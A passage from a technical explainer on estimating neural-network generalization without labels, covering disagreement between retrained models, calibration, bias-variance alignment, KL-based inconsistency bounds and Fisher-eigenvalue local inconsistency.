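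Kirsch and Gal's CIFAR-10 curves show that calibration differs between subsets of the test images chosen by disagreement. This does not refute the defense above, because a new random sample from the same distribution would contain the same mixture of easy and uncertain images. The difference is more of a concern for someone who wants to estimate the error on a particular subset, such as photographs taken at night.

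Other evidence counts against calibration. Calibration implies that disagreement equals error, so a clear gap between the two proves that calibration has failed. Johnson and Zhang found such a gap on ImageNet without any change of distribution. The 9-point shortfall on CIFAR-100 is another example, with a measured CACE of almost 0.4. Calibration on familiar data is therefore a reasonable working assumption for some combinations of dataset and training procedure, but a developer who changes either has to make the assumption again.

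Nobody has proved why ensembles should be calibrated. Earlier studies had found that single networks are usually overconfident and that ensembles usually are not, but those studies mostly averaged the networks' probabilities instead of counting their top classes. Jiang and colleagues think it might help to consider Allen-Zhu and Li's hypothesis that different starting weights lead networks to rely on different useful features. One network might recognize a cat mainly by its ears and another by its fur. This could explain why a new seed has nearly the same effect as new data, but Jiang and colleagues did not test whether it leads to calibration.

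### Easy images and hard images

Nakkiran and Bansal had earlier considered a simpler explanation, in which every input is either easy, so that every run classifies it correctly, or so hard that every run picks a class at random. On an easy input, error and disagreement are both zero. With ten classes, a run is wrong on a hard input with probability 0.9, and two runs disagree on it with the same probability. Error and disagreement would then be equal for each input separately.

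Real test images do not divide up this way. If they did, either none or 90% of the runs would misclassify any given CIFAR-10 image, but Jiang and colleagues found shares spread over the whole range in between. As with Nakkiran and Bansal's kernel machines, disagreement is higher than error on many images and lower on many others.

The two-class case shows how the differences can cancel. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of runs misclassify an image, two runs disagree on it with probability $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, which equals $\varepsilon$ only when $\varepsilon$ is 0 or ½. In the earlier example of 1,000 photographs that 80% of models call cats, error is 0.2 and disagreement is 0.32 on each of the 800 cats. On each of the 200 dogs, error is 0.8 and disagreement is again 0.32. Disagreement differs from error on every photograph, but both average 0.32 over the group because the overestimates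 of 0.12 on the 800 cats cancel the underestimates of 0.48 on the 200 dogs.

### Bias and variance

Another regularity does hold for many individual images. In *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off*, Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2023) studied the squared loss, the squared distance between a model's predicted probabilities and the correct answer (probability 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest). For each test image, they averaged the probabilities of many retrained models. The *squared bias* is the squared distance from that average to the correct answer, and the *variance* is the average squared distance from each model's probabilities to that average. The two add up to the expected squared loss.

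On images that the models classified correctly, the variance was approximately equal to the squared bias. Chen and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the two quantities for four residual networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and found $R^2$ values between 0.977 and 0.996 and slopes between 0.88 and 0.96. On misclassified images, the squared bias was larger than the variance. The pattern became clearer as the networks got bigger and was absent in a very small one. The results were nearly the same whether the models had different training samples or only different seeds.

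For models that put all their probability on one class, the variance on an input equals the expected disagreement, and squared bias plus variance equals twice the expected error. The generalization disagreement equality therefore holds for these models exactly when squared bias equals variance on average over inputs.

The image-by-image finding does not supply the missing explanation. With two classes and all-or-nothing predictions, the squared bias is $2\varepsilon^2$ and the variance is $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. They are equal only when $\varepsilon$ is 0 or ½, just as in the account of easy and hard images. The alignment that Chen and colleagues measured depends on the graded probabilities that networks output. Their main theoretical explanation is also calibration. They prove that if the averaged probabilities are calibrated, the squared bias exceeds the variance, on average, by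 the uncertainty left in the individual models' outputs. When the models are fully certain, the squared bias and the variance are therefore equal on average.

They also give a derivation that does not assume calibration. It starts from "neural collapse", a highly regular arrangement of a network's last layer that tends to emerge late in training. For two classes and a particular form of added noise, it bounds the squared bias at about three times the variance, which is much looser than what they observed.

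Chen and colleagues suggest using the variance to estimate error on individual images without labels. But the variance aligns with the bias only on correctly classified images, and identifying those requires labels. On misclassified images, the variance underestimates the bias. The alignment also disappears when they split the cross-entropy loss into bias and variance using KL divergence.

### Does disagreement add anything to confidence?

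The theorem also applies to a single model, using the probabilities it already outputs. If those probabilities were calibrated in the class-aggregated sense, two classes drawn at random from the model's output would differ at a rate equal to the error rate of such draws, so no second training run would be necessary. Retraining helps because ensembles tend to be better calibrated than single networks, which matters when the goal is to estimate the error rate itself.

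Calibration matters less to someone who only wants to find the predictions most likely to be wrong, since a model can be overconfident throughout and still give its mistakes the lowest confidence. Kalita and Singh (2026) examined this task in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* They made six mild changes to each input image: a two-degree rotation, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint noise, a light blur and JPEG compression. They didn't change the model's weights, so their results apply only indirectly to retrained models.

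They recorded how often the predicted class stayed the same (label stability) and how much the top probability changed, then combined the two into a consistency score. They compared this score with the top probability on the original image by measuring how often each ranks a randomly chosen correct prediction above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance.

| Models | Top probability | Consistency score | Label stability alone |
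|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks, only the last layer retrained | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Transformers, only the last layer retrained | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |

The top probability did better in each family, and the consistency score took 8 to 15 times as long to compute for the first group. Label stability, the closest counterpart to a disagreement rate, did worst and was no better than chance among predictions with a top probability of at least 0.9.

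Kalita and Singh trace this to the *margin*, the difference between the two highest raw scores that a network computes before turning its scores into probabilities. If changing an image moves the vector of raw scores by a distance $d$, the predicted class can change only if the margin is at most $\sqrt{2}\,d$. Stability can therefore add information only if the raw scores move further for wrong predictions than for correct ones with the same margin. Among images with similar margins, they hardly did, and the distance separated correct from wrong predictions with a score of just 0.515. A changed prediction mostly indicates a small margin, which the original output already contains.

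The exceptions were inputs on which confidence was misleading. On images with heavy noise, the consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. It also detected images that an attacker had altered to cause confident mistakes, scoring 0.83 against 0.37 for the top probability when the alterations were smallest. But an attacker who took the check into account could evade it, though far fewer attacks then succeeded. Combining consistency with confidence helped on noisy images only after the researchers fitted the combination to labeled examples of similar noise.

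They also tried to estimate accuracy on corrupted images without labels. One existing method uses labeled data to set a confidence threshold so that the share of predictions below it matches the known error rate, then takes the share of new predictions below that threshold as the estimated error. Its accuracy estimates were off by 4.9 points on average. Averaging the confidences was off by 9.1 points, and using the consistency score instead of confidence in the threshold method was off by 12.4.

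Retraining might still reveal more than altering images does, because wrong predictions could shift more between training runs than correct ones with the same margin. Kalita and Singh did not test this. Their closest experiment trained five last layers on one shared network, which barely improved on a single last layer (0.854 against 0.851). In both lines of work, averaging worked better than measuring disagreement. On the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, the average confidence over flipped and shifted copies of an image scored 0.939, against 0.920 for the original image alone. Kirsch and Gal got a better-calibrated ensemble by averaging their 25 networks' probabilities than by counting top classes. Disagreement is more useful when those probabilities are unavailable, as with a model whose owner releases only its predicted classes.

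## Does divergence between retrained models predict the generalization gap?

A developer who has the models' full predicted probabilities can compare the models in more detail than by counting how often their predicted classes differ. Johnson and Zhang studied whether one such comparison, the average KL divergence between retrained models, predicts the generalization gap (test loss minus training loss). They proved an upper bound on the gap that depends partly on this divergence, then trained many image classifiers to find out when the divergence and the gap rise and fall together.

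### Inconsistency and instability

Johnson and Zhang treat a training procedure $P$ as a random function. It takes a sample $Z$ of $n$ labeled examples and returns weights $\Theta$, which vary with the starting weights, the order of the data and any random changes to the images. Changing a setting, such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), gives a different procedure. For a new input $X$, the model with weights $\Theta$ outputs the probabilities $f(\Theta,X)$.

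*Inconsistency* is the average KL divergence between two models, $\Theta$ and $\Theta'$, from separate runs on the same training sample:

$$C_P=\mathbb{E}_{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_{\Theta,\Theta'}\,\mathbb{E}_{X}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(\Theta,X)\,\|\,f(\Theta',X)\big).$$

*Instability* compares different training samples. If $\bar f_Z(X)$ is the average prediction of all models that the procedure could produce from sample $Z$, and $Z'$ is a second sample of the same size, then

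$$S_P=\mathbb{E}_{Z,Z'}\,\mathbb{E}_{X}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar f_Z(X)\,\|\,\bar f_{Z'}(X)\big).$$

Suppose that on any training sample, half of the runs give a photograph a 0.9 probability of being a cat and the other half give it 0.5. Two runs on the same sample often differ, so inconsistency is positive, but the average prediction is 0.7 for every sample, so instability is zero. If instead every run on one sample gives 0.9 and every run on another gives 0.5, inconsistency is zero and instability is positive. Neither quantity involves the true class of $X$, so unlabeled inputs are enough to estimate both.

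The bound also depends on the *mutual information* $I_P$ between the training sample and the weights, which measures how much information the weights contain about the sample. It is the KL divergence from the distribution of weights over runs on one sample to their distribution over runs on all possible samples, averaged over samples. If the weights did not depend on the training data, $I_P$ would be zero.

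### The bound

Let $D_P=C_P+S_P$ be the total divergence (not to be confused with the disagreement rate $D$ of earlier formulas). The bound covers losses between 0 and 1 that do not change too abruptly with the predictions: if the absolute changes in the predicted probabilities add up to $t$, the loss may change by at most $\gamma t/2$. For such a loss, the gap averaged over training samples and runs satisfies

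$$\text{expected gap}\;\le\;\inf_{\lambda>0}\left[\gamma^2\psi(\lambda)\,\lambda\,D_P+\frac{I_P}{\lambda n}\right],\qquad \psi(\lambda)=\frac{e^{\lambda}-\lambda-1}{\lambda^2}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is a free number, and the bound uses whichever value makes the bracket smallest. If $I_P\le n\gamma^2D_P$, we can choose $\lambda=\sqrt{I_P/(n\gamma^2D_P)}$. This $\lambda$ is at most 1, so $\psi(\lambda)$ is below 1, and neither term in the bracket exceeds $\gamma\sqrt{D_PI_P/n}$. Therefore

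$$\text{expected gap}\;\le\;2\gamma\sqrt{\frac{D_P\,I_P}{n}}.$$

The proof compares each model with the average prediction over all runs and all training samples. That average does not depend on the particular sample, so its expected gap is zero, and subtracting its loss from the model's loss leaves the expected gap unchanged. The difference in loss is small if all the models predict nearly the same thing, and $D_P$ limits how much their predictions vary. $I_P$ limits how closely the procedure can fit the weights to chance features of the sample. A procedure can overfit badly only if its predictions vary and its weights fit those chance features. If all the models it could choose make the same predictions, the choice among them cannot cause overfitting.

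Lower divergence therefore lowers the bound only if the mutual information does not rise enough to offset it. For example, halving $D_P$ while doubling $I_P$ leaves the bound unchanged. The two may well move in opposite directions, because a more random procedure produces models that differ more but depend less on the sample. In the extreme case, models with random starting weights and no training can differ a great deal, but their gap is zero because they have learned nothing from the data.

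Nobody can check this trade-off directly or compute the bound in practice, because estimating $I_P$ would require comparing distributions over all of a network's weights. If the loss is one minus the probability given to the correct class, then $\gamma=1$. With 4,000 training images and $D_P=0.5$, which is within the range measured on CIFAR-10, the simpler bound then falls below 0.1 only if $I_P$ is below 20 nats, or about 29 bits. The network in those experiments had about 1.5 million weights.

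The bound is loose for deterministic training. Fixing the random seed makes inconsistency zero, but different samples still lead to different models, so instability and $D_P$ remain positive. Each sample also leads to exactly one set of weights, which makes the mutual information very large. If no two samples led to the same weights, the weights would identify the sample completely. A model trained with a fixed seed may generalize as well as any other, but the bound is too loose to establish this. Johnson and Zhang note that earlier bounds based on mutual information have the same weakness.

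The theorem also assumes a bounded loss, but the experiments use cross-entropy, which has no upper limit. Johnson and Zhang write that a more complex analysis could remove this assumption. More importantly, an upper bound on the generalization gap does not imply that the gap rises whenever the divergence does, so that had to be tested.

### How to measure the divergence

For each training procedure, Johnson and Zhang took four training samples that shared no examples. They trained eight models per sample for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and four per sample for ImageNet, for a total of 32 or 16 training runs per procedure. To avoid overlap, the samples had to be small, with 4,000 images for the CIFAR datasets and 120,000 for ImageNet, about a tenth of the full set.

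They gave all the models the same unlabeled inputs, which were in neither the training nor the test data. They estimated inconsistency as the average KL divergence between models trained on the same sample. To estimate instability, they averaged the probabilities from the models trained on each sample, then computed the KL divergence between the averages for different samples. They needed labels only to train the models and to measure the true gap for comparison.

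The procedures differed mainly in learning rate and training length, which ranged from 25 to 2,000 passes through the data on CIFAR and from 10 to 200 on ImageNet. Johnson and Zhang left out the few procedures whose training loss was still very high, because divergence between barely trained models mostly reflects their random starting weights.

### Randomness at the end of training

The first experiments kept the learning rate constant and used *iterate averaging*, which takes a running average of the weights as the final model. After each step, the new average was 99.9% of the old average plus 0.1% of the current weights, so the final model was roughly an average over the last thousand steps. Total divergence rose with the gap on all three datasets. For some procedures on CIFAR, the gap grew for most of training and then began to shrink, and the divergence shrank with it.

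Without averaging, divergence tracked the generalization gap only among procedures with the same learning rate. For a given gap, divergence was larger at higher learning rates. Most of this increase was in inconsistency, and instability hardly changed.

With a constant learning rate, the weights keep moving around a low point of the loss near the end of training. The last few batches push each run in a slightly different direction, and a larger learning rate makes these pushes stronger. Two runs can therefore give different probabilities just because they stopped at different moments. The same noise probably lowers $I_P$ by making the final weights depend less on the training sample, so the extra divergence doesn't necessarily mean a larger generalization gap.

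Kim and colleagues derive an approximation that helps to separate the causes. They assume that the weights from different runs scatter evenly in every direction around a center, with a small variance $s^2$ for each weight. Inconsistency on a given training sample is then approximately

$$s^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(F),$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the predicted probabilities respond to small changes in the weights, and $\mathrm{Tr}(F)$ is the sum of its diagonal entries. A larger learning rate can raise $s^2$, and with it inconsistency, even if $F$ stays the same. The assumption of small, even scatter suits noise from the last few steps better than it suits runs with different starting weights, which can end far apart.

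Johnson and Zhang concluded that training procedures are comparable only when their final randomness is equally low. Iterate averaging achieves this, and so does lowering the learning rate toward zero, since the last steps then barely change the weights. Among procedures that used either method, total divergence tracked the generalization gap across all the settings tested. On CIFAR-10, the settings included two network sizes, two batch sizes, two levels of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), constant and decaying learning rates, and training with and without data augmentation. They tested fewer variations on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and constant learning rates were overrepresented throughout.

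Procedures that perform well usually meet this condition. But a developer who compares two constant learning rates without averaging could easily conclude, wrongly, that the larger rate gives a larger generalization gap.

### Inconsistency is nearly enough by itself

When final randomness was low, adding instability barely improved the ranking. The table gives Kendall's $\tau$ between each measure and the generalization gap, first over all pairs of procedures and then averaged over comparisons that changed only one setting.

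| Measure and comparison | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency, all pairs | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Inconsistency plus instability, all pairs | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Inconsistency, one setting changed | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Inconsistency plus instability, one setting changed | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

A $\tau$ of 0.83 means inconsistency orders about 91% of pairs correctly. The theorem weights inconsistency and instability equally, so it does not explain why instability adds so little. In these experiments, each tracked the gap on its own when final randomness was low, so either one may carry most of the information in their sum.

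Measuring inconsistency requires only repeated runs on one training sample, which can be the full dataset, whereas measuring instability requires several separate samples, each of which can contain only a fraction of the available labeled data. Johnson and Zhang could therefore use four models per procedure and nearly full-size training sets when they later compared inconsistency with sharpness and tested training methods that reduce inconsistency.

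The lower figures for ImageNet with one setting changed are a reason for some caution. They are noisy because some settings took only a few values, but they are more relevant to a developer deciding whether to change one setting. The high overall figure is probably due largely to training length, since longer training generally raised both the gap and the divergence. Johnson and Zhang compared inconsistency with random numbers and with a rule of thumb that favors settings associated with good generalization, such as small batches and large weight decay. The rule of thumb had a $\tau$ between 0.38 and 0.52 on roughly the same set of models. They did not compare inconsistency with training loss, although measuring it takes no extra computation and it usually falls as the gap grows.

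### Inconsistency and disagreement predict different things

Two unsure models can predict different classes while the KL divergence between them is almost zero, as in the earlier example with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. If both models later become confident, and one gives two dog breeds probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 while the other gives them 0.05 and 0.90, the divergence rises to 2.46, but this still counts as one disagreement. Inconsistency can therefore rise during training while disagreement falls.

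Johnson and Zhang trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on a tenth of ImageNet for different lengths of time. As training got longer, inconsistency rose along with the generalization gap. Disagreement fell along with test error, then rose toward the end.

They also compared how well the two measures rank individual models from procedures with low final randomness. The table gives $\tau$ for all of these models and, in parentheses, for only those with fairly low training loss (at most 0.15 on CIFAR-10, 1.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 on ImageNet).

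| Measure and target | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency and the gap in loss | 0.69 (0.82) | 0.81 (0.78) | 0.92 (0.93) |
| Disagreement and the gap in loss | 0.58 (0.82) | 0.39 (0.73) | 0.47 (0.80) |
| Inconsistency and test error | 0.46 (0.53) | 0.14 (0.50) | −0.20 (0.13) |
| Disagreement and test error | 0.68 (0.66) | 0.63 (0.65) | 0.25 (0.25) |

Inconsistency predicts the generalization gap better than disagreement does. Disagreement is better for predicting test error, though on ImageNet it predicts neither well. Inconsistency's advantage in predicting the gap shrinks when the high-loss models are removed. Johnson and Zhang attribute this to the tendency of models with low training loss to be more confident on new inputs.

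The theory also covers disagreement when models are very confident. Johnson and Zhang prove a version of the bound that replaces KL divergence with the square of the summed absolute differences between the two models' predicted probabilities. If both models put nearly all their probability on one class, this quantity is about 4 when they choose different classes and about 0 when they choose the same one, so its average is about four times the disagreement rate. In limited tests, this version of inconsistency ranked generalization gaps about as well as the KL version, or slightly better.

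### Where disagreement stops matching test error

Earlier tests of whether disagreement matches test error used models with almost no training error, but Johnson and Zhang also included models that stopped training sooner. Disagreement remained close to test error on CIFAR-10 but was far below it on ImageNet. For ImageNet models using ResNet-50 with a constant learning rate and iterate averaging, disagreement was roughly 22% to 28%, while test error was roughly 40% to 50%.

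The exact identity for two models gives a minimum for how many errors they share. If they disagree on 25% of the test images and their mean error is 45%, the share of images on which both predict the same wrong class is 20% plus half the share on which exactly one of them is wrong. Both models therefore give the same wrong answer on at least a fifth of the test images.

These ImageNet models misclassified 24.9% of their training images on average. Subtracting that from their disagreement rate of about 25% would give an estimated generalization gap of almost zero, but the true gap in error was around 20 percentage points.

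Training error is probably not the only reason for the failure. The match was also imperfect on CIFAR-100, as it had been for Jiang and colleagues, even though the median model in the same experiment misclassified only 0.1% of its training images. The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 experiments differ in number of classes, image difficulty and network, and they do not separate the effects of these differences.

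Even among the models with low final randomness, for which inconsistency tracked the generalization gap, disagreement was close to test error only on CIFAR-10. A developer therefore can't assume that a setting where inconsistency predicts the gap is also one where disagreement estimates test error.

### A ranking of procedures

Inconsistency can rank training procedures, but it cannot give the gap in percentage points. Its scale also differs between datasets. On ImageNet, the gap in loss reached nearly 3 while inconsistency stayed at around 1 or below. On CIFAR-10, the gap stayed below 2 although inconsistency reached about 1.5. Estimating the gap from inconsistency would require labeled test data for at least a few models on the same task.

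A model can also have a small gap and a high test error. In the ImageNet experiments without restrictions on training loss, $\tau$ between inconsistency and test error was −0.20, so the less consistent of two models was slightly more likely to have the lower error. The most consistent models had often trained too briefly to learn much. Inconsistency is more useful for choosing between models with similar training loss, because the one with the smaller gap then also has the lower test loss.

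### Later evidence

No later study seems to have repeated these measurements and compared them with the generalization gap. Two studies have measured nearly the same quantity for other purposes in language models, which predict the next word or piece of a word. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) uses the expected KL divergence between models with different seeds to describe how similar their predictions are in a given context. Earlier studies used the correlation between predictions instead, but two untrained models that both give almost equal probability to every word have almost uncorrelated predictions, even though their probabilities barely differ.

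*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compares nine training runs of Pythia 410M, a language model with about 410 million weights. The runs had different starting weights and data orders. Two runs diverged from the rest much more than the others did, and both had sudden jumps in loss during training and performed unusually. This suggests that divergence can reveal a failed run without labels. The comparison does not test the relation that Johnson and Zhang found, because a model can perform badly on both its training data and new data, with little gap between them.

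Kim and colleagues describe the inconsistency results as promising but consider the measure impractical because it requires several trained models. They test a replacement that needs only one.

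## Can one trained model be enough, if its weights are perturbed?

Kim and colleagues avoid repeated training by making small changes to the weights of one trained model. Their intuition is that a well-trained model's predictions should not change much when its weights move slightly.

### The worst nearby change

Let $\theta$ be the model's $m$ weights, treated as one long vector, and let $\delta$ be a change to them. The length of $\delta$, written $\|\delta\|$, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. *Local inconsistency* is the largest average KL divergence that any change of length at most $\rho$ can produce:

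$$S_\rho(\theta)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(\theta,x)\,\|\,f(\theta+\delta,x)\big).$$

The average is over unlabeled inputs $x$, and the researcher chooses $\rho$. If $\rho$ is 0.1 and the model has a million weights, $\delta$ can move one weight by 0.1 or every weight by 0.0001. The same $\delta$ applies to all inputs, so a change that alters predictions on only a few of them has little effect on the average.

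For small changes, there is a simple approximation. The divergence is zero at $\delta=0$ and is never negative, so $\delta=0$ is a minimum. The slope there is zero, and the divergence at first grows with the square of the change. Suppose $\delta$ changes the raw score of class $k$ by $d_k$ on some input. The KL divergence on that input is then approximately

$$\tfrac12\Big[\sum_k p_k d_k^2-\Big(\sum_k p_k d_k\Big)^2\Big],$$

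which is half the variance of the score changes, with each class weighted by its predicted probability $p_k$. If every score rises by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same and this variance is zero.

Each $d_k$ is approximately proportional to the size of $\delta$, so averaging over inputs gives $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. An eigenvector of $F$ is a direction that $F$ stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. Among all changes of length $\rho$, the one along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue $\lambda$ has the greatest effect. Therefore

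$$S_\rho(\theta)\approx\tfrac12\rho^2\lambda.$$

As long as this approximation holds, doubling $\rho$ multiplies every model's value by four and leaves their ranking unchanged.

A logistic model with two classes multiplies each number in the input by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, and converts the score into a probability. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.9 for an input of length 2, and $\rho$ is 0.1. The score changes most when $\delta$ points along the input, by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The Fisher matrix has one nonzero eigenvalue, $\lambda$ = 0.9 × 0.1 × 2² = 0.36, so local inconsistency is about ½ × 0.1² × 0.36 = 0.0018. The exact divergence is 0.0019 if the change lowers the probability (to 0.88) and 0.0017 if it raises it (to 0.92).

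If the model instead gives a probability of 0.99, $\lambda$ falls to about 0.04 and local inconsistency to 0.0002, whether the prediction is right or wrong.

### How to find the change

Trying every direction in a space with a million dimensions is impossible, so Kim and colleagues search as follows:

1. Start from a small random $\delta$.
2. Compute the gradient of the average KL divergence with respect to $\delta$, which is the direction in which the divergence rises fastest.
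3. Replace $\delta$ with a vector of length $\rho$ in that direction.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they have run $K$ times in total, then report the divergence at the final $\delta$.

The random start is necessary because the gradient is zero at $\delta=0$, so there is no direction to follow. The loss usually has some slope at the trained weights, but computing that slope requires labels.

For small changes, the gradient of $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$ is $F\delta$, so each round multiplies $\delta$ by $F$ and rescales it. This is *power iteration*, a standard method for finding the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The random start is a mixture of all the eigenvectors, and each round multiplies every component by its own eigenvalue. For example, suppose two eigenvalues are 10 and 5, the rest are zero, and the start contains equal amounts of the two leading eigenvectors. After one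 round, the ratio between them is 2 to 1 and the estimate is 90% of the maximum. After three rounds, the ratio is 8 to 1 and the estimate is 99% of the maximum.

The first round removes the components with eigenvalue zero. The Fisher matrix of a trained network tends to have a few large eigenvalues, roughly as many as there are classes, with the rest close to zero. One round therefore removes most of the irrelevant part of the random start, but it can leave a mixture of several leading directions. The estimate cannot exceed the true maximum on the same inputs, because every $\delta$ that the search tries is an allowed change.

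Kim and colleagues checked the method on a network that sorts points in a plane into three classes. The network has only 5,393 weights, so its whole Fisher matrix can be computed. The method reached 99.77% of the maximum found by an exhaustive search from 20 starting points with 200 steps each. For a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, three rounds were enough for a good approximation.

Each round takes about as much compute as one training step on the same number of images, so the whole estimate takes far less than a second training run. When Kim and colleagues compared local inconsistency with the generalization gap, they used three rounds for a small convolutional network and one for the Wide ResNet. After one round, the result still depends on the random start, and they suggest averaging over about ten starts.

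### Worst-case and random changes

A researcher could skip the search and average the divergence over random changes of length $\rho$. The result would be approximately

$$\tfrac12\rho^2\,\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(F)}{m}.$$

The trace, $\mathrm{Tr}(F)$, is the sum of all the eigenvalues, so this formula has the average eigenvalue where local inconsistency has the largest one.

Suppose a network with a million weights has ten eigenvalues of 10 and the rest are zero. With $\rho$ = 0.1, the worst change gives a divergence of 0.05, while a random change of the same length gives 0.0000005 on average, which is 100,000 times less. Almost all of the random change is in directions that don't affect the predictions. In the experiment with points in a plane, random noise of length 0.5 barely moved the boundaries between classes, while changes of the same length from a single round of the search moved them substantially.

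The random version gives smaller values, but this does not make it a worse predictor of generalization, since a researcher could use larger changes. It matters more that the two versions can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose model A has one eigenvalue of 10, model B has ten eigenvalues of 5, and all their other eigenvalues are zero. Model A has twice the local inconsistency of model B. But its trace is 10 and model B's is 50, so if the models are the same size, random changes affect model B five times as much.

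### Does retraining scatter the weights evenly?

Kim and colleagues connect local inconsistency to inconsistency between retrained models through their approximation for the latter, $s^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(F)$, which assumes that retraining scatters the weights evenly with variance $s^2$. They set $s^2=\rho^2/m$, which puts a typical retrained model at a distance of about $\rho$. Then

$$\frac{\text{local inconsistency}}{\text{inconsistency}}\approx\frac{m\lambda}{2\,\mathrm{Tr}(F)}.$$

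The largest eigenvalue is at least the average eigenvalue and at most the sum of all of them, so this ratio is between ½ and $m/2$, which is 500,000 for a million weights. The range is much narrower if the largest eigenvalues, about one per class, make up most of the trace. With ten classes, $\lambda$ is then at least about a tenth of the trace, and the ratio is between 50,000 and 500,000. The ratio can still differ between models by a factor of ten, which is more than enough to reverse a ranking, as with models A and B. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it could differ by a factor of 1,000.

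Setting $s^2=\rho^2/m$ is also a problem because the researcher fixes $\rho$ for all models, whereas $s$ depends on the training procedure. Local inconsistency therefore misses any difference in inconsistency that comes only from wider scatter.

Whether the scatter is even in all directions depends on the noise in training. Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2020), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization*, worked out where SGD ends up when the loss is a quadratic bowl. In a direction where the loss has curvature $h$ and the gradient has noise variance $c$, a learning rate of $\alpha$ leads to a variance in the weights of

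$$\frac{\alpha c}{h(2-\alpha h)}\approx\frac{\alpha c}{2h}$$

when the learning rate is small. The scatter is therefore even only if the noise is proportional to the curvature.

Some evidence supports this proportionality. Thomas and colleagues trained small networks on images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels and computed the noise and curvature matrices exactly. After the early part of training, the matrices were closely aligned, although the noise matrix was larger. But alignment in the steep directions is only weak evidence of alignment in the nearly flat ones, which make up most of a large network's weight space. In these flat directions, the formula divides one number close to zero by another.

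Runs with different starting weights fit the assumption even less well, because they can end with very different weights and still behave identically. For example, swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, changes a network's weights but not its predictions. Kim and colleagues also derive limits on the ratio for uneven scatter, but the upper limit becomes infinite if the weights do not scatter at all in some direction. The link between the two measures is therefore a reason to try local inconsistency, and Kim and colleagues call the argument heuristic.

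### The generalization bound

Kim and colleagues also give an upper bound on test loss that contains the largest Fisher eigenvalue. They adapt it from a theorem by Luo, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. With high probability over the choice of $n$ training examples,

$$\text{test loss}\le\text{training loss}+\frac{\rho^2}{2}(\lambda_{\text{train}}+\varepsilon)+\frac{B\,m^{3/2}\rho^3}{6}+\frac{L}{2\sqrt n}\sqrt{m\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{\|\theta\|^2}{\rho^2}\Big)+\dots}$$

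Here $\lambda_{\text{train}}$ is the largest Fisher eigenvalue on the training inputs, $L$ is the highest possible loss, and $B$ bounds the third derivatives of the loss. The dots stand for smaller terms.

The proof adds random noise to the weights and assumes this does not lower the test loss on average. A standard theorem then limits how far the average test loss of the noisy models can exceed their average training loss. Finally, the proof uses the loss's curvature at the trained weights to estimate how much the noise raises the training loss.

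The largest eigenvalue appears in this last step. The average effect of random noise depends on the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Luo and colleagues replace each curvature with the largest one. In the example with ten eigenvalues of 10 among a million, that makes the curvature term 100,000 times larger than necessary. The theorem is about random changes, so it provides no reason to prefer the worst-case measure.

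Kim and colleagues then replace the Hessian with the Fisher matrix. The Hessian equals the Fisher matrix plus a remainder, which is small when the predicted probabilities are close to the training labels. The allowance $\varepsilon$ covers this remainder. The substitution is reasonable for models that fit nearly every training example, but less so for models whose training is stopped early.

The term with $m^{3/2}\rho^3$ causes more trouble. It limits the error from treating the loss as a quadratic bowl, and it grows quickly with the number of weights because a loss with $m$ weights has $m^3$ third derivatives. For a million weights, $m^{3/2}$ is a billion. With $\rho$ = 0.1 and $B$ = 1, the term is

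$$\frac{10^9\times 10^{-3}}{6}\approx 167{,}000,$$

which is useless if the loss is at most 1. To bring it below 0.1, $\rho$ would have to be less than about 0.0008. The curvature term would then be only about 0.000004 for an eigenvalue of 10, so local inconsistency would contribute almost nothing to the bound. A much smaller $B$ would help, but nobody has measured it for these networks.

A smaller $\rho$ also increases the last term. With 50,000 training examples and a million weights, that term exceeds $L$ whenever the weight vector is longer than about $0.47\rho$. The bound is then trivial, since the loss can never exceed $L$. Avoiding this would require a perturbation about twice as long as the weight vector, which is not small. Kim and colleagues abbreviate this term to $O(1/\sqrt n)$ in their main text, which omits its dependence on the number of weights. They present the bound as theoretical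 motivation for keeping local inconsistency low during training, but for networks of this size it places no useful limit on the test loss.

The bound and the experiments also use different inputs. The eigenvalue in the bound comes from the training inputs, whereas Kim and colleagues measured local inconsistency on 5,000 held-out images. The difference could be large for a model that fits its training data almost perfectly. Such a model's predictions are nearly certain on every training image, which shrinks the Fisher matrix, as in the logistic example. Its predictions are often less certain on new images. Local inconsistency on held-out images may therefore predict generalization partly because it reflects the uncertainty of predictions on new inputs, which the bound does not cover.

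### What labels add to curvature

In 1976, the statistician Kei Takeuchi derived a formula that estimates the generalization gap for models whose loss is smooth and bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point. The formula shows what any label-free measure of curvature must leave out.

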